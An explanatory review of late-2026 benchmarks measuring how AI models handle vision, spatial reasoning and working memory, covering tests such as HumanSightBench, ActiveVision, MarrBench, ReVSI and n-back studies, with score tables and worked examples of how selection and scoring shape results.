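Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read the failed answers and assign a cause to each. It attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, attributed 72% to visual perception. In 173 of 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

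The 73% figure mostly reflects weaker models. The six lowest-ranked models produced about two thirds of all the wrong answers and the top five only 9%, so the figure could be quite different for the best models. It also depends on the exam's mix of questions, 58% of which have an image.

Some failures are refusals rather than mistakes about the picture or the text. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its reliability from 67.4% to 63.0%.

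### Reasoning effort

Extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon far more with symbols than with pictures. Kelly and colleagues ran the model at low and high effort and got the following family scores.

| Category | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and symbolic | 55.1 | 97.5 | 42.4 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1 | 83.7 | 20.6 |
| Spatial | 67.9 | 73.1 | 5.2 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 | 3.1 |

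The same pattern appears in the average over all 18 models. High effort added 26 points on tasks such as reversing or editing a string of letters, and 1.9 points on counting objects. A plausible reason is that a model can write out a string and work through it letter by letter, but writing more text doesn't add detail to a picture.

However, the effect of more reasoning effort varies a lot between models. With more effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% on vision, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. With 51 vision families, the margin of error on one of these scores is often about 13 points, so Carbon's gain of 3.1 points is hard to distinguish from zero. A little reasoning may also be enough, since Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning, 30.5% with low effort and 29.2% with high effort.

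### Would people pass?

The people who checked the seeds were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 used in the exam. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher with a single try. The models also answered the variants, but Kelly and colleagues found these about as hard as the seeds. The comparison favours people, because the third stage removed every seed that two or more of the four checkers got wrong. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time.

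No person took the sixteen-fold test. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering correctly each time would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because some questions are easier than others and a person who had seen a question four times would probably remember the answer. But it means we can't assume a human score of 100% when judging GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

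People and models differ more clearly in which tasks they find hard. On the candidate seed questions, people did best with vision (84%) and worst with mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%). On the final seed questions, the models averaged lowest on vision (83%) and highest on mathematical and symbolic tasks (98%). Across 19 of the narrow skills, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

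People and models also differ in which questions they find hard. Models did slightly worse on seeds that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%). A question's difficulty for people therefore barely predicts its difficulty for a model, at least among questions that most people can solve.

### What selection does to a score

Every question in the exam was included because at least one model on the panel failed it, so we can't conclude from GPT-6.2 Astra's score that it gets 2% of everyday questions wrong. To estimate that error rate, we would also need its results on the easy questions that no model on the panel failed. New questions are set to be selected the same way, since Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that the leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

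Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected even more directly for questions that models fail when they built *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025 they asked students on a graduate AI course for five questions each that looked easy but that the best chatbots got wrong. Of the 235 questions left after cleaning, 43 are about an image, about 108 need only text, and the rest require the model to produce a picture. The scores are averages over four tries.

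| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 58.7 |

The table probably exaggerates the progress between generations. Students looked for mistakes by the chatbots of autumn 2025, so the questions target those models' weak spots. A newer model with different weak spots would score higher even if it were no better overall. The scores with images have standard errors of six or seven points. Santelmo and colleagues didn't test people.

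Selection is a less convincing explanation for the gap between text and image scores. Questions of both kinds were included only if a chatbot got them wrong, yet all four models did worse with images. The same is true of *Humanity's First Exam*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel that chose the seeds for every category, yet its reliability was 80.9% on mathematical and symbolic families and 21.1% on vision. Text questions were often included because of an occasional slip or a weak model, while the failures on images were more serious and shared by more models.

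How high models score on such tests depends heavily on how the questions were selected, because tasks that people find easy can differ in how hard they are for models. *HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, contains 2,876 visual questions. Three adults had to answer each one correctly within 60 seconds, and questions that were too easy for models were then removed. A question counts as solved if the model gets it right at least once in three tries. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%. The same model scored higher on the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, despite a far stricter requirement. It got all sixteen answers right for 73.9% of them.

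Because HumanSightBench requires all three adults to succeed at each task, people would score close to 100% by construction. Nobody measured how a new group of people would do. The adults could also zoom in on the original image, while the researchers shrank the images for some models, though not for GPT-6 Astra.

### How text recognition can look both solved and weak

Models read clean text very well. In the REST study, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the text in nearly all the sharpest pictures perfectly. But on the 1,318 text-recognition questions in HumanSightBench, the best model, Qwen-3.8-Max, scored 62.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.0%. Both results can be right, for at least three reasons.

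Selection alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose that researchers collect 10,000 labels, and that every model they try can read 9,600 of them. They drop those and keep the other 400. A model that misreads 150 of the original labels would score 98.5% on the full collection and 62.5% on the remaining 400, although it reads exactly as well in both cases. (The figures are invented, as HumanSightBench doesn't give the number of questions removed in this way.)

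In the remaining questions, models also lose points by guessing the expected word. One question shows a comic speech bubble with the word "cirto". The researchers print answers from four models, including GPT-6 Astra, and all four read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. Guessing this way raises scores on tests made of ordinary documents, where most words are spelled as expected, but it fails when someone has deliberately chosen a misspelled word. HumanSightBench also contains 300 questions about text in less common languages, where a model has less experience to guess from.

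Finally, a model's score depends heavily on how much text it must get right at once. A model that gets 99.5% of characters right will copy only about 61% of 100-character passages without an error, if the errors are independent. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied similar strictness to whole images. They listed about four essential facts for each of 1,038 crowded pictures, documents and screens, and had models describe the images. A description that gets any of these facts wrong scores zero, however good the rest is. The best of 25 models, Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o scored 12.6%. Wei and colleagues argue that this method matches how people judge descriptions better than averaging does, since a single wrong digit can make a financial table useless. Averaging may be more sensible for a photograph of a beach.

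### Tasks that need more than one look

People rarely take in a complicated picture at a glance. To follow one cable through a tangle, they move their eyes along it and go back when they lose it. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a test called ActiveVision around tasks of this kind in July 2026. It has 17 tasks in three groups:

- In the scanning tasks, the answer depends on things scattered all over the picture, such as the number of separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph.
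- In the tracing tasks, the model follows a line or a chain of arrows and reports what it passes.
- In the comparison tasks, it looks for shapes that match a template or for differences between two panels.

Software generates the layout of each picture at random, with irregular shapes and positions, and an image model then turns it into a realistic photograph. The random layout prevents a model from describing the picture once and then reasoning from the description, as it could with "six red circles on the left and three blue squares on the right". Twenty dots in arbitrary positions have 190 distances between pairs, and no short description contains them all, so whoever answers the question has to keep going back to the picture.

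A model's design doesn't make clear whether it can do that. The encoder processes the image only once, but the model can draw on different visual tokens at each step of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how models behave, using 85 pictures, five per task.

| | Right out of 85 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 81.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2 |
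| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

People took 34 seconds per picture on average. GPT-5.5 got two questions right without seeing the pictures. Raising its reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each answer nearly a hundred times as expensive.

Unlike the other tests here, ActiveVision takes its pictures from a generator rather than from known failures, and people answered the same 85 questions as the models under the same scoring rule. That makes its gap between people and models the most convincing of the four, although the researchers picked the tasks because they expected models to struggle. Only three people took part, but the gap is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

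The errors fit the idea that models don't go back to the picture. In the tracing tasks that ask for an ordered list, most answers went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed a list. In two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 at medium effort or higher missed every real difference and almost always reported that nothing had changed. But other explanations also fit. For example, if the encoder blurs two neighbouring strands of rope into one vector, a model can't tell which strand is which, no matter how many times it returns to that vector.

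Zhang and colleagues also let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, while GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. The programs could measure and match shapes fairly well, but tracing remained difficult, and no agent solved any picture that required counting tangled loops. In one maze, the program misclassified the shadow of a hedge as a path, and the agent looked at the resulting route through the hedge and accepted it. Each picture took an agent 12 to 15 minutes.

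All these models are out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on *Humanity's First Exam* with a single try, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, so GPT-5.5's 10.6% on ActiveVision is a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

### Counting

Counting is among the weakest skills in all four tests. On the 131 counting questions in HumanSightBench, no model got more than 27.5% right, even with the best of three tries. In Blind-Spots-Bench, the best score was 57.1%, though on only 21 questions. On ActiveVision, models counted too few objects, missing a larger share as the true number rose.

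The two tests with the lowest scores also contain many objects. In one HumanSightBench question, the model has to count the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and four models gave totals between 16 and 171. To get this right within the 60-second limit, a person would have to count almost two rings per second in a picture that also has rings of other colours. Ordinary adults are unlikely to find this easy, so the label "easy" may not fit every question.

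Models can also misjudge small numbers of objects, possibly because they don't count at all. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several models dips at six or seven objects and recovers at eight to ten. Counting one by one should get less accurate as the number rises, so this pattern fits better with judging the number from the overall arrangement, as people do with the dots on a die.

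### History: "Vision language models are blind"

The 2024 paper "Vision language models are blind" made models' trouble with such tasks widely known. Its test, BlindTest, consists of very simple geometric questions, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The paper describes them as questions that a sighted person never misses, but the leading models of the time missed many of them.

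Models now do well on many of the tests researchers built in that period. According to Zhang and colleagues, three other tests designed to make models look at the image (MMVP, MMStar and CV-Bench) are now largely saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. Newer tests still reveal failures, partly because researchers now use the latest models to search for them. GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable enough with pictures that the word "blind" no longer fits it.

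## Vision and spatial skill beside people and specialist systems

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, from September 2026, compares six leading models with people and specialist systems on 55 existing benchmarks, grouped into 34 capabilities that range from reading text to finding the pancreas in a CT scan. This is a much broader test than a set of questions chosen because models fail them, which can't measure how well a model handles vision as a whole. The researchers preferred hard benchmarks, including a few built to expose failures, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday pictures.

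GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best score of the six on 32 of the 34 capabilities. Here are some of its results. Higher is better except in the last two rows, which give errors.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Reference system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | – | 95.8 |
| 3D spatial reasoning | 89.6 | – | 94.1 |
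| Counting | 82.7 | – | 94.0 |
| Finding objects in a picture | 89.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Outlining objects in a picture | 81.3 | 77.0 | – |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 | – |
| Locating a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 46.5 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |
| Depth (error) | 0.63 | 0.44 | – |
| 3D reconstruction (error) | 1.40 | 0.61 | – |

Astra is level with people at reading text and reasoning about flat layouts, where leads of 0.1 and 0.2 points are too small to be meaningful. It makes almost twice as many mistakes as people in 3D spatial reasoning (10.4% against 5.9%) and nearly three times as many in counting (17.3% against 6.0%). It is far behind both people and a specialist system in pathology, where the task includes outlining cell nuclei and naming their types.

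The other five models read text nearly as well as Astra, with scores from 93.8 to 97.5, but they fall well behind it in 3D spatial reasoning, where the best of them scored 77.2. In finding objects, Qwen 3.8-Max came close to Astra with 87.0, while Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1.

The reference scores need careful interpretation because they come from different studies, and each benchmark's makers recruited and tested people in their own way. On medical questions the human reference is only 45.5%, below all six models, so its meaning depends heavily on who was tested. The reference systems for depth and pathology are specialists, but the one for locating a described object in 3D is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025. All six models beat it, which shows progress among general models but doesn't show how a specialist would do. People score 95.0 on that task.

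### Interpreting a scene and measuring it

The researchers see a pattern in these results. Models have come further in understanding what a picture shows than in measuring it or reproducing it faithfully. Depth estimation is the clearest example of measuring. The task is to state, for every pixel, how far the camera was from the surface shown there. The usual score is the absolute relative error, averaged over all *N* pixels:

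AbsRel = (1/*N*) × sum of |estimated distance − true distance| / true distance

The error at each point is the difference between the estimated and true distances, divided by the true distance, so placing a wall at 5 metres when it is 4 metres away gives an error of 0.25. Astra's average error was 0.63 and the specialist's was 0.44, so these test images must be difficult even for a system built for the job. A map that put everything at distance zero would score 1.00, and Kimi K3 (1.00), Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.19) and Qwen 3.8-Max (1.29) did no better than that. Their maps may still have looked sensible, because an overestimate can produce an error well above 1, and a few nearby surfaces placed far away can raise the average a lot.

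3D reconstruction starts from several photographs of one scene. Software combines the model's depth estimates with the camera positions to place every visible point in a shared space. Depth errors do extra damage here because they can differ between photographs. If a model puts a table top at 2 metres in one photograph and at 2.5 metres in the next, the reconstruction may contain two table tops. Astra's error, measured as the distance between the reconstructed points and the real surfaces, was 2.3 times the specialist's.

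Models also do badly at repairing damaged photographs. Astra, working with an image generator, scored 17.7 decibels against 30.7 for a specialist system. Every 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold difference in squared error per pixel, so Astra's squared error was about twenty times as large. Its repair of one dark photograph of a bowling alley looked plausible, but it showed five pins instead of four, added pins to an empty lane and changed the lane number.

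Astra beats the specialist at finding objects, which seems to contradict the pattern because the task requires a model to give positions. But the scoring is lenient, with a tolerance for error that depth estimation lacks. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. A square box could be a third of its width too far to the left and still pass.

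Other results fit the pattern less well. In pathology, Astra could often locate and outline a nucleus but not identify its type, which is a failure of interpretation. The depth scores also depend on more than judging distance. A language model can't easily write out a number for each of several hundred thousand pixels, so the models either described surfaces and a few reference points or wrote code, and software produced the full map. Astra's maps had the right general layout but smoothed over fine detail. A model that judged distances well but described them coarsely would produce the same kind of map.

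More reasoning closed some of the gaps, bringing Astra up to the reference level in 2D spatial reasoning and in drawing 3D boxes around objects, but at up to 13 times the cost. Astra also counted better when it first used tools to point to each object.

### Drawing the answer

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, compared interpreting and measuring within the same tasks. In November 2026 they gave ten models 54 classic problems of computer vision, such as tracing edges, outlining cells and marking what has changed between two pictures. The model has to draw its answer under an unusual restriction:

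1. The model looks at the image through a viewing tool, which can enlarge a part, change the contrast or add a grid with coordinates.
2. It writes a program that draws the answer, for example an outline through a list of points. The program has no access to the image, so it can't find the outline by processing pixels.
3. The model can lay its drawing over the image, look at the result and correct the program.
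4. Software runs the final program without the image and compares the drawing with a hidden correct one.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these three is uncertain. Qwen 3.8-Max came next with 37.8. Each task has some checks for roughly the right content and others for exact shape and position. All ten models scored higher on the rough checks than on the exact ones, by 14.0 to 36.4 points. Simple image-processing programs with direct access to the pixels showed no such gap, so the gap isn't an automatic result of how the checks work.

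This agrees with *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, but the cause of the lost accuracy is uncertain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it could be the model's vision, its memory of the outline or its ability to turn the outline into code. Nobody tested people under the same restriction, and a person who had to describe an outline as a list of coordinates would lose detail too.

The restriction may also cap some scores. The software rejects programs with too much data, to stop models from copying the image into them. The researchers wrote programs that obeyed the rules and got full marks on the 40 tasks with computer-generated images. They report no such check for the 14 tasks with real images, where the best models did worst. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40.8 on them, compared with 73.8 on the others, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25.4 compared with 72.4. One of the tasks is to trace the blood vessels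 in a retina image. A specialist network with direct access to the pixels scored 97.5, and the best agent scored 18.8. Some of that difference comes from having to draw the vessels, which branch into ever finer lines, with a short program.

Most tasks have only one test image, and each model tried each task once. The gap between rough and exact checks is more reliable than any single task score because it appears in every model.

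### Turning objects, changing viewpoint and remembering a layout

Human spatial reasoning involves several abilities. *11Plus-Bench* (2025) summarises psychological research that separates mental rotation (imagining an object turning) from perspective taking (imagining standing somewhere else). Remembering the layout of a building after walking through it is another skill.

Models are much better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 scored 91.25% on flat shapes and 30.00% on solid ones. The best model in that study scored about a point above people on flat shapes and 45 points below them on solid ones. These results are from August 2025, so newer models may do much better.

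Perspective taking was still a weakness in several tests from 2026. In *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% overall and people scored 87.8%. The widest gap between people and the best model on any task was 51 points, on perspective taking. In *SpatialSkill* (September 2026), the best model scored 51.9% on perspective questions about city scenes, compared with 87.4% for people. On general-knowledge questions about the same kind of scene, the best model scored 73.4%, only five points below people. The overall leader in that study was Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, so these scores don't represent the frontier.

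*Same Space or Not* (2026), from October, includes a stronger model. The test shows four images, and the model has to find the one that contradicts the others because an object in it is different, has moved or has turned. People were right 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. The model's scores varied enormously with the type of change:

| What changed | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|
| One object replaced another | 92.1 |
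| An object moved | 27.2 |
| An object turned | 7.2 |

A model can notice a replaced object just by recognising what is in each image, but to notice that a chair has turned, it has to work out which way the chair faces in each image and allow for the change in camera position. No model exceeded 9.5% on turned objects, while people scored 76.0%. Guessing at random among the four images would give 25%, so something about these questions led the models to choose wrong images systematically.

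These results are hard to reconcile with Astra's score of 89.6 for 3D spatial reasoning, only 4.5 points below people. The tests evidently differ in how precisely a model has to judge angles and positions, so a single score for "3D reasoning" can't describe performance on both kinds of test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found a similar split within one model. GPT-6 Astra was right every time about where a region lay relative to the camera, but only 56.7% of the time about which way an object faced. The paper's question groups are small, some with fewer than ten questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

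### Layouts from video, and a benchmark that needed rebuilding

VSI-Bench is the best-known test of remembering a layout. Models watch videos of someone walking through indoor spaces, then answer about 5,000 questions, such as how many chairs there are or how far the sofa is from the door. Its scores turned out to be misleading. *ReVSI* (April 2026) reports that many reference answers came from faulty 3D scans, which missed objects that are plainly visible in the videos. Models also usually receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video, and some questions were about objects that appear in none of those frames.

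The counting questions were also flawed because a program that always answered "2" would score 62% without watching anything. The right answer was 2 for 53% of the questions, and close answers earn part of the marks. The scoring uses ten limits on relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and an answer gets a tenth of the marks for each limit that its error is below. If there are three chairs and a model answers two, its error is 33%, which is below four of the limits (50%, 45%, 40% and 35%), so it gets 40% of the marks.

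The researchers re-annotated the scenes, wrote new questions and checked that each one can be answered from the frames the model receives.

| Model | All tasks: VSI-Bench | All tasks: ReVSI | Counting: VSI-Bench | Counting: ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 60.9 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 | 73.9 | 43.8 |
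| Most common answer | 34.0 | 31.4 | 62.1 | 52.2 |

On the old benchmark, two open models counted far better than Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse than a program that always answers "2". On the new one, the order was reversed. In a further test that helps explain why, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object, so the correct count was zero. People always answered zero. GPT-5.2 did so 74.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3% and InternVL3.5-38B 9.1%. InternVL3.5-38B almost never answered zero even when the video was completely black. Models with extra training on spatial questions did worst, answering zero at most 8.1% of the time. They had apparently learned what rooms usually contain, which helps on a test made from ordinary rooms.

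The strongest models here date from late 2025. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (October 2026) raised an open model's ReVSI score from 55.9% to 60.2% without retraining it, nearly matching Gemini 3 Pro. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, whose benchmarks include VSI-Bench, gives GPT-6 Astra 74.3 and people 82.6 for video understanding in general.

### One spatial problem as text and as a picture

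A model that fails a spatial question may have misjudged where things are, or it may have known where they are and reasoned badly. To separate the two, researchers pose the same problem in writing. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, did this with a benchmark called SPACE, based on psychologists' tests of people and animals. One of its written perspective questions uses this grid, where digits mark places and zeros are empty:

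```
0 3 0 0
1 6 0 0
0 7 2 0
0 4 8 0
```

The model has to imagine standing at 7 and facing 2, and say at what clockwise angle it would find 1. The options are −115°, 165°, −135° and −75°. One way to solve it is:

1. Find the places. The 7 is in the third row and second column, the 2 is in the third row and third column, and the 1 is in the second row and first column.
2. Work out the direction of view. The 2 is one step to the right of the 7, so the viewer faces right.
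3. Work out the direction of the target. The 1 is one step left of the 7 and one step up, so it lies diagonally up and to the left.
4. Find the angle between them. Turning anticlockwise from right to up takes 90°, and another 45° reaches the diagonal. Anticlockwise angles are negative here, so the answer is −135°.

In the picture version, small drawings of objects replace the digits. The task might be to stand by a bat, face a book and point to an apple. Suppose these are arranged like 7, 2 and 1, with 100 pixels between neighbouring columns and rows. The last three steps stay the same, but the model must now estimate the positions from the image. If it places the apple 45 pixels too high, the angle comes out as −124.6°, which is closer to −115° than to −135°. The model would then choose the wrong option even though its reasoning was correct.

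The results for this type of question were as follows. Guessing would give 25%.

| | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4v | 28.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8 | 50.0 |

People did slightly better with the picture, while the three models, all now long out of date, did 28 to 40 points better with the text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless blame a lack of spatial ability rather than poor vision, because GPT-4o answered 92% of simple questions about such pictures correctly. But those questions asked which objects were present and whether one was to the left of another, which a model can answer from rough positions. The models' gains with text suggest that poor vision was a large part of the problem. Their reasoning was also imperfect, since even with text they scored 7.5 to 25 points below people. SPACE's mental rotation questions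 can't separate poor vision from weak spatial reasoning, because the written version uses flat shapes and the pictures show solid ones.

Several later studies also suggest that seeing is a weak point in spatial tasks. In *Sophon* (2026), LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, scored 47% on two-way questions about the positions of points when it got the image and 89% when it got the coordinates as text instead. In *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026), models recovered much of their lost accuracy when they got a correct written description of the 3D scene along with the image. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, reports that on mazes and maps, models given only text beat multimodal models given the image.

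Written coordinates remove the need to see the scene, but they also supply exact measurements. These turn a spatial problem into arithmetic, which models are very good at. Better results with coordinates therefore fit well with the idea that models recognise what is in a scene but measure it poorly. They don't show that models could reason equally well from rough estimates, as people do.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested three models on a task that requires no reasoning. They had to copy 15-by-15 grids in which each cell was filled or empty. All the grids were images, but one version showed the cells as the characters "#" and ".", and the other showed them as black and white squares. The copies were scored by F1, which combines the share of cells the model marked as filled that were correct with the share of the actual filled cells that it found.

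| Model | Characters | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

Filling in as many squares as Claude did, but at random, would score about 23%. Adding grid lines hardly helped Claude. Writing a 1 or a 0 inside each square raised Claude's score to about 80% and Gemini's to about 86% on the three grids where this was tried. These models, from early 2026, located marks far more accurately when the marks were characters, so at least part of their spatial difficulty arose before any reasoning. The test used only 15 grids and included no human scores.

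Some evidence, however, suggests that spatial reasoning holds models back more than perception does. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) reports that the original VSI-Bench study reached this conclusion, and its own results support it. Once the prompt explained which calculation to do, Claude models did no better with exact coordinates than with Ferrara's drawings of domino chains.

Models also trail people on some spatial tasks when scenes are described in words. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, turned scenes into detailed written descriptions with distances and angles, and asked almost 3,900 questions about them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 59.5%, and people scored 74.4%. The model equalled people at describing a scene from another viewpoint (72.7% against 71.2%). Models were far behind at this skill in the picture tests, so the main obstacle there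 seems to be getting positions and directions out of the image. But Gemini 3 Flash was well behind people at mental rotation (45.0% against 68.0%) and at judging whether different views were consistent (50.5% against 75.0%). The descriptions came partly from other AI models, and although people checked the questions, a missing detail could still make some of them harder than they would be with the original scene.

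## Holding and updating information: tests of working memory

Answering a question about a room described in words takes working memory, because the reader has to keep track of where everything is. People can hold about four chunks in working memory, according to *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). A chunk can be a digit, a word or a whole familiar idea. Tests of capacity often give people a second task to do while they remember. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes the operation span task, in which a person judges whether (3 × 4) + 11 = 20 is correct, memorises the word BEAR, then gets another sum and another word. Other tests measure updating (replacing old information with new) or resistance to interference (keeping similar items apart), both of which help a person remember today's parking space instead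 of yesterday's.

A language model has the whole text in its context window, but it still has to find the right part and use it. It does this with attention, which gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the token that holds the answer has the score *s*\*, its weight is:

*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + sum of e^(*s*) over all other tokens)

Suppose that this token scores 10 and that 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0. Its weight is 22,026 / 23,026, or about 96%. One rival that also scores 10 brings it down to 49%. A single similar item can therefore do more damage than a thousand unrelated ones. (Real models have many attention heads in many layers, so this is only a sketch.)

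### The n-back test

In an *n*-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier. In 2-back, the final R in T, R, K, R is a match, but the final R in R, T, K, R isn't, because the earlier R is three steps back. Psychologists call such near misses lures.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the test to 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The prompt contains three solved examples, and the correct answers for earlier letters stay visible, so one mistake can't lead to the next. The score is *d′*, the standard measure in human studies:

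*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches, and z converts each rate into standard deviations. Guessing gives a score of zero. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had the following scores. The last column converts them into accuracy for a model that makes both kinds of error equally often.

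| Steps back | *d′* | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.28 | 98% |
| 2 | 2.42 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 74% |
| 6 | 1.15 | 72% |

The median score across all 15 models fell from 2.57 at one step (about 90%) to 0.52 at six (about 60%). Lures caused most of the errors. At 2-back, the typical model labeled 79% of the lures that were one step off as matches, but only 4% of other non-matches. People also mistake lures for matches.

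The models still had the information. When they missed a true match, the attention heads that contribute most to this task had usually found the right letter. A simple classifier that read the models' internal vectors could also tell lures from matches almost perfectly, and it was right in most of the cases where the model mistook a lure for a match. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer immediately without writing anything down, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best models.

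### History: the first n-back studies

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) was the first study to give a chatbot the n-back test. It hypothesized that language models, like people, have a limited working memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) suggests that models may instead score poorly because they do a different task from the one given. Weak models made the errors one would expect if they were doing, for example, 1-back instead of 3-back. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, tended to start with the right task and drift to another as its errors accumulated.

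Gong, who also worked on the 2023 study, checked whether models had drifted from the instructed rule to another one. In 76 of 90 cases, the instructed rule best fitted the model's answers, and the exceptions were all small models at four or more steps. Drift may therefore explain some low scores but not the whole decline.

### One updating task by hand

In the list test that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the model might start with the list 10, 20, 30, append 40 and then reverse the list, which gives 40, 30, 20, 10. Even GPT-4 passed, so a test has to make models hold more information to find a weakness.

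*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) uses a stream of entries that keep overwriting each other. Its smallest example has three categories with four values each. The first column below shows what the model reads, and the others show what a careful reader would have in mind after each entry.

| New entry | Visual art | Tools | Landform |
|---|---|---|---|
| visual art: Braque | Braque | – | – |
| tools: hook remover | Braque | hook remover | – |
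| visual art: Pollock | Pollock | hook remover | – |
| landform: moraine | Pollock | hook remover | moraine |
| visual art: Basquiat | Basquiat | hook remover | moraine |
| tools: plunger | Basquiat | plunger | moraine |
| landform: plain | Basquiat | plunger | plain |
| tools: ruler | Basquiat | ruler | plain |
| visual art: seascape | seascape | ruler | plain |
| landform: valley | seascape | ruler | valley |
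| tools: hammer | seascape | hammer | valley |
| landform: dune | seascape | hammer | dune |

The model then has to give the current value of each category, which is the one in the last row. The typical error for visual art is to answer "Basquiat", an earlier value, instead of "seascape". A person who kept only the latest row in mind would no longer remember "Basquiat" and so could not confuse the two. The model's input still contains all four values, each next to the words "visual art", and only their order shows which is current.

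### What happens as the updates pile up

This is easy with three categories. Wang and Sun used 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 values for each, and tested models ranging from 0.6 billion weights to the largest commercial systems of spring 2025. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Most of the wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. With few values, these came from just before the correct one. As the number grew, they came from further back, and under the heaviest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Wang and Sun cite experiments with people in which accuracy levels off after a certain number of updates.

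More values also make the text longer. To separate the effects of interference and text length, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with all 46. Text length can't explain that drop, but interference may not fully explain it either, because reporting 46 values also takes a much longer answer.

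Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped, and the errors then clustered among the values given just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values and gets an answer, as if that task were finished and a new one were starting. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it had with 30 to 45 without it.

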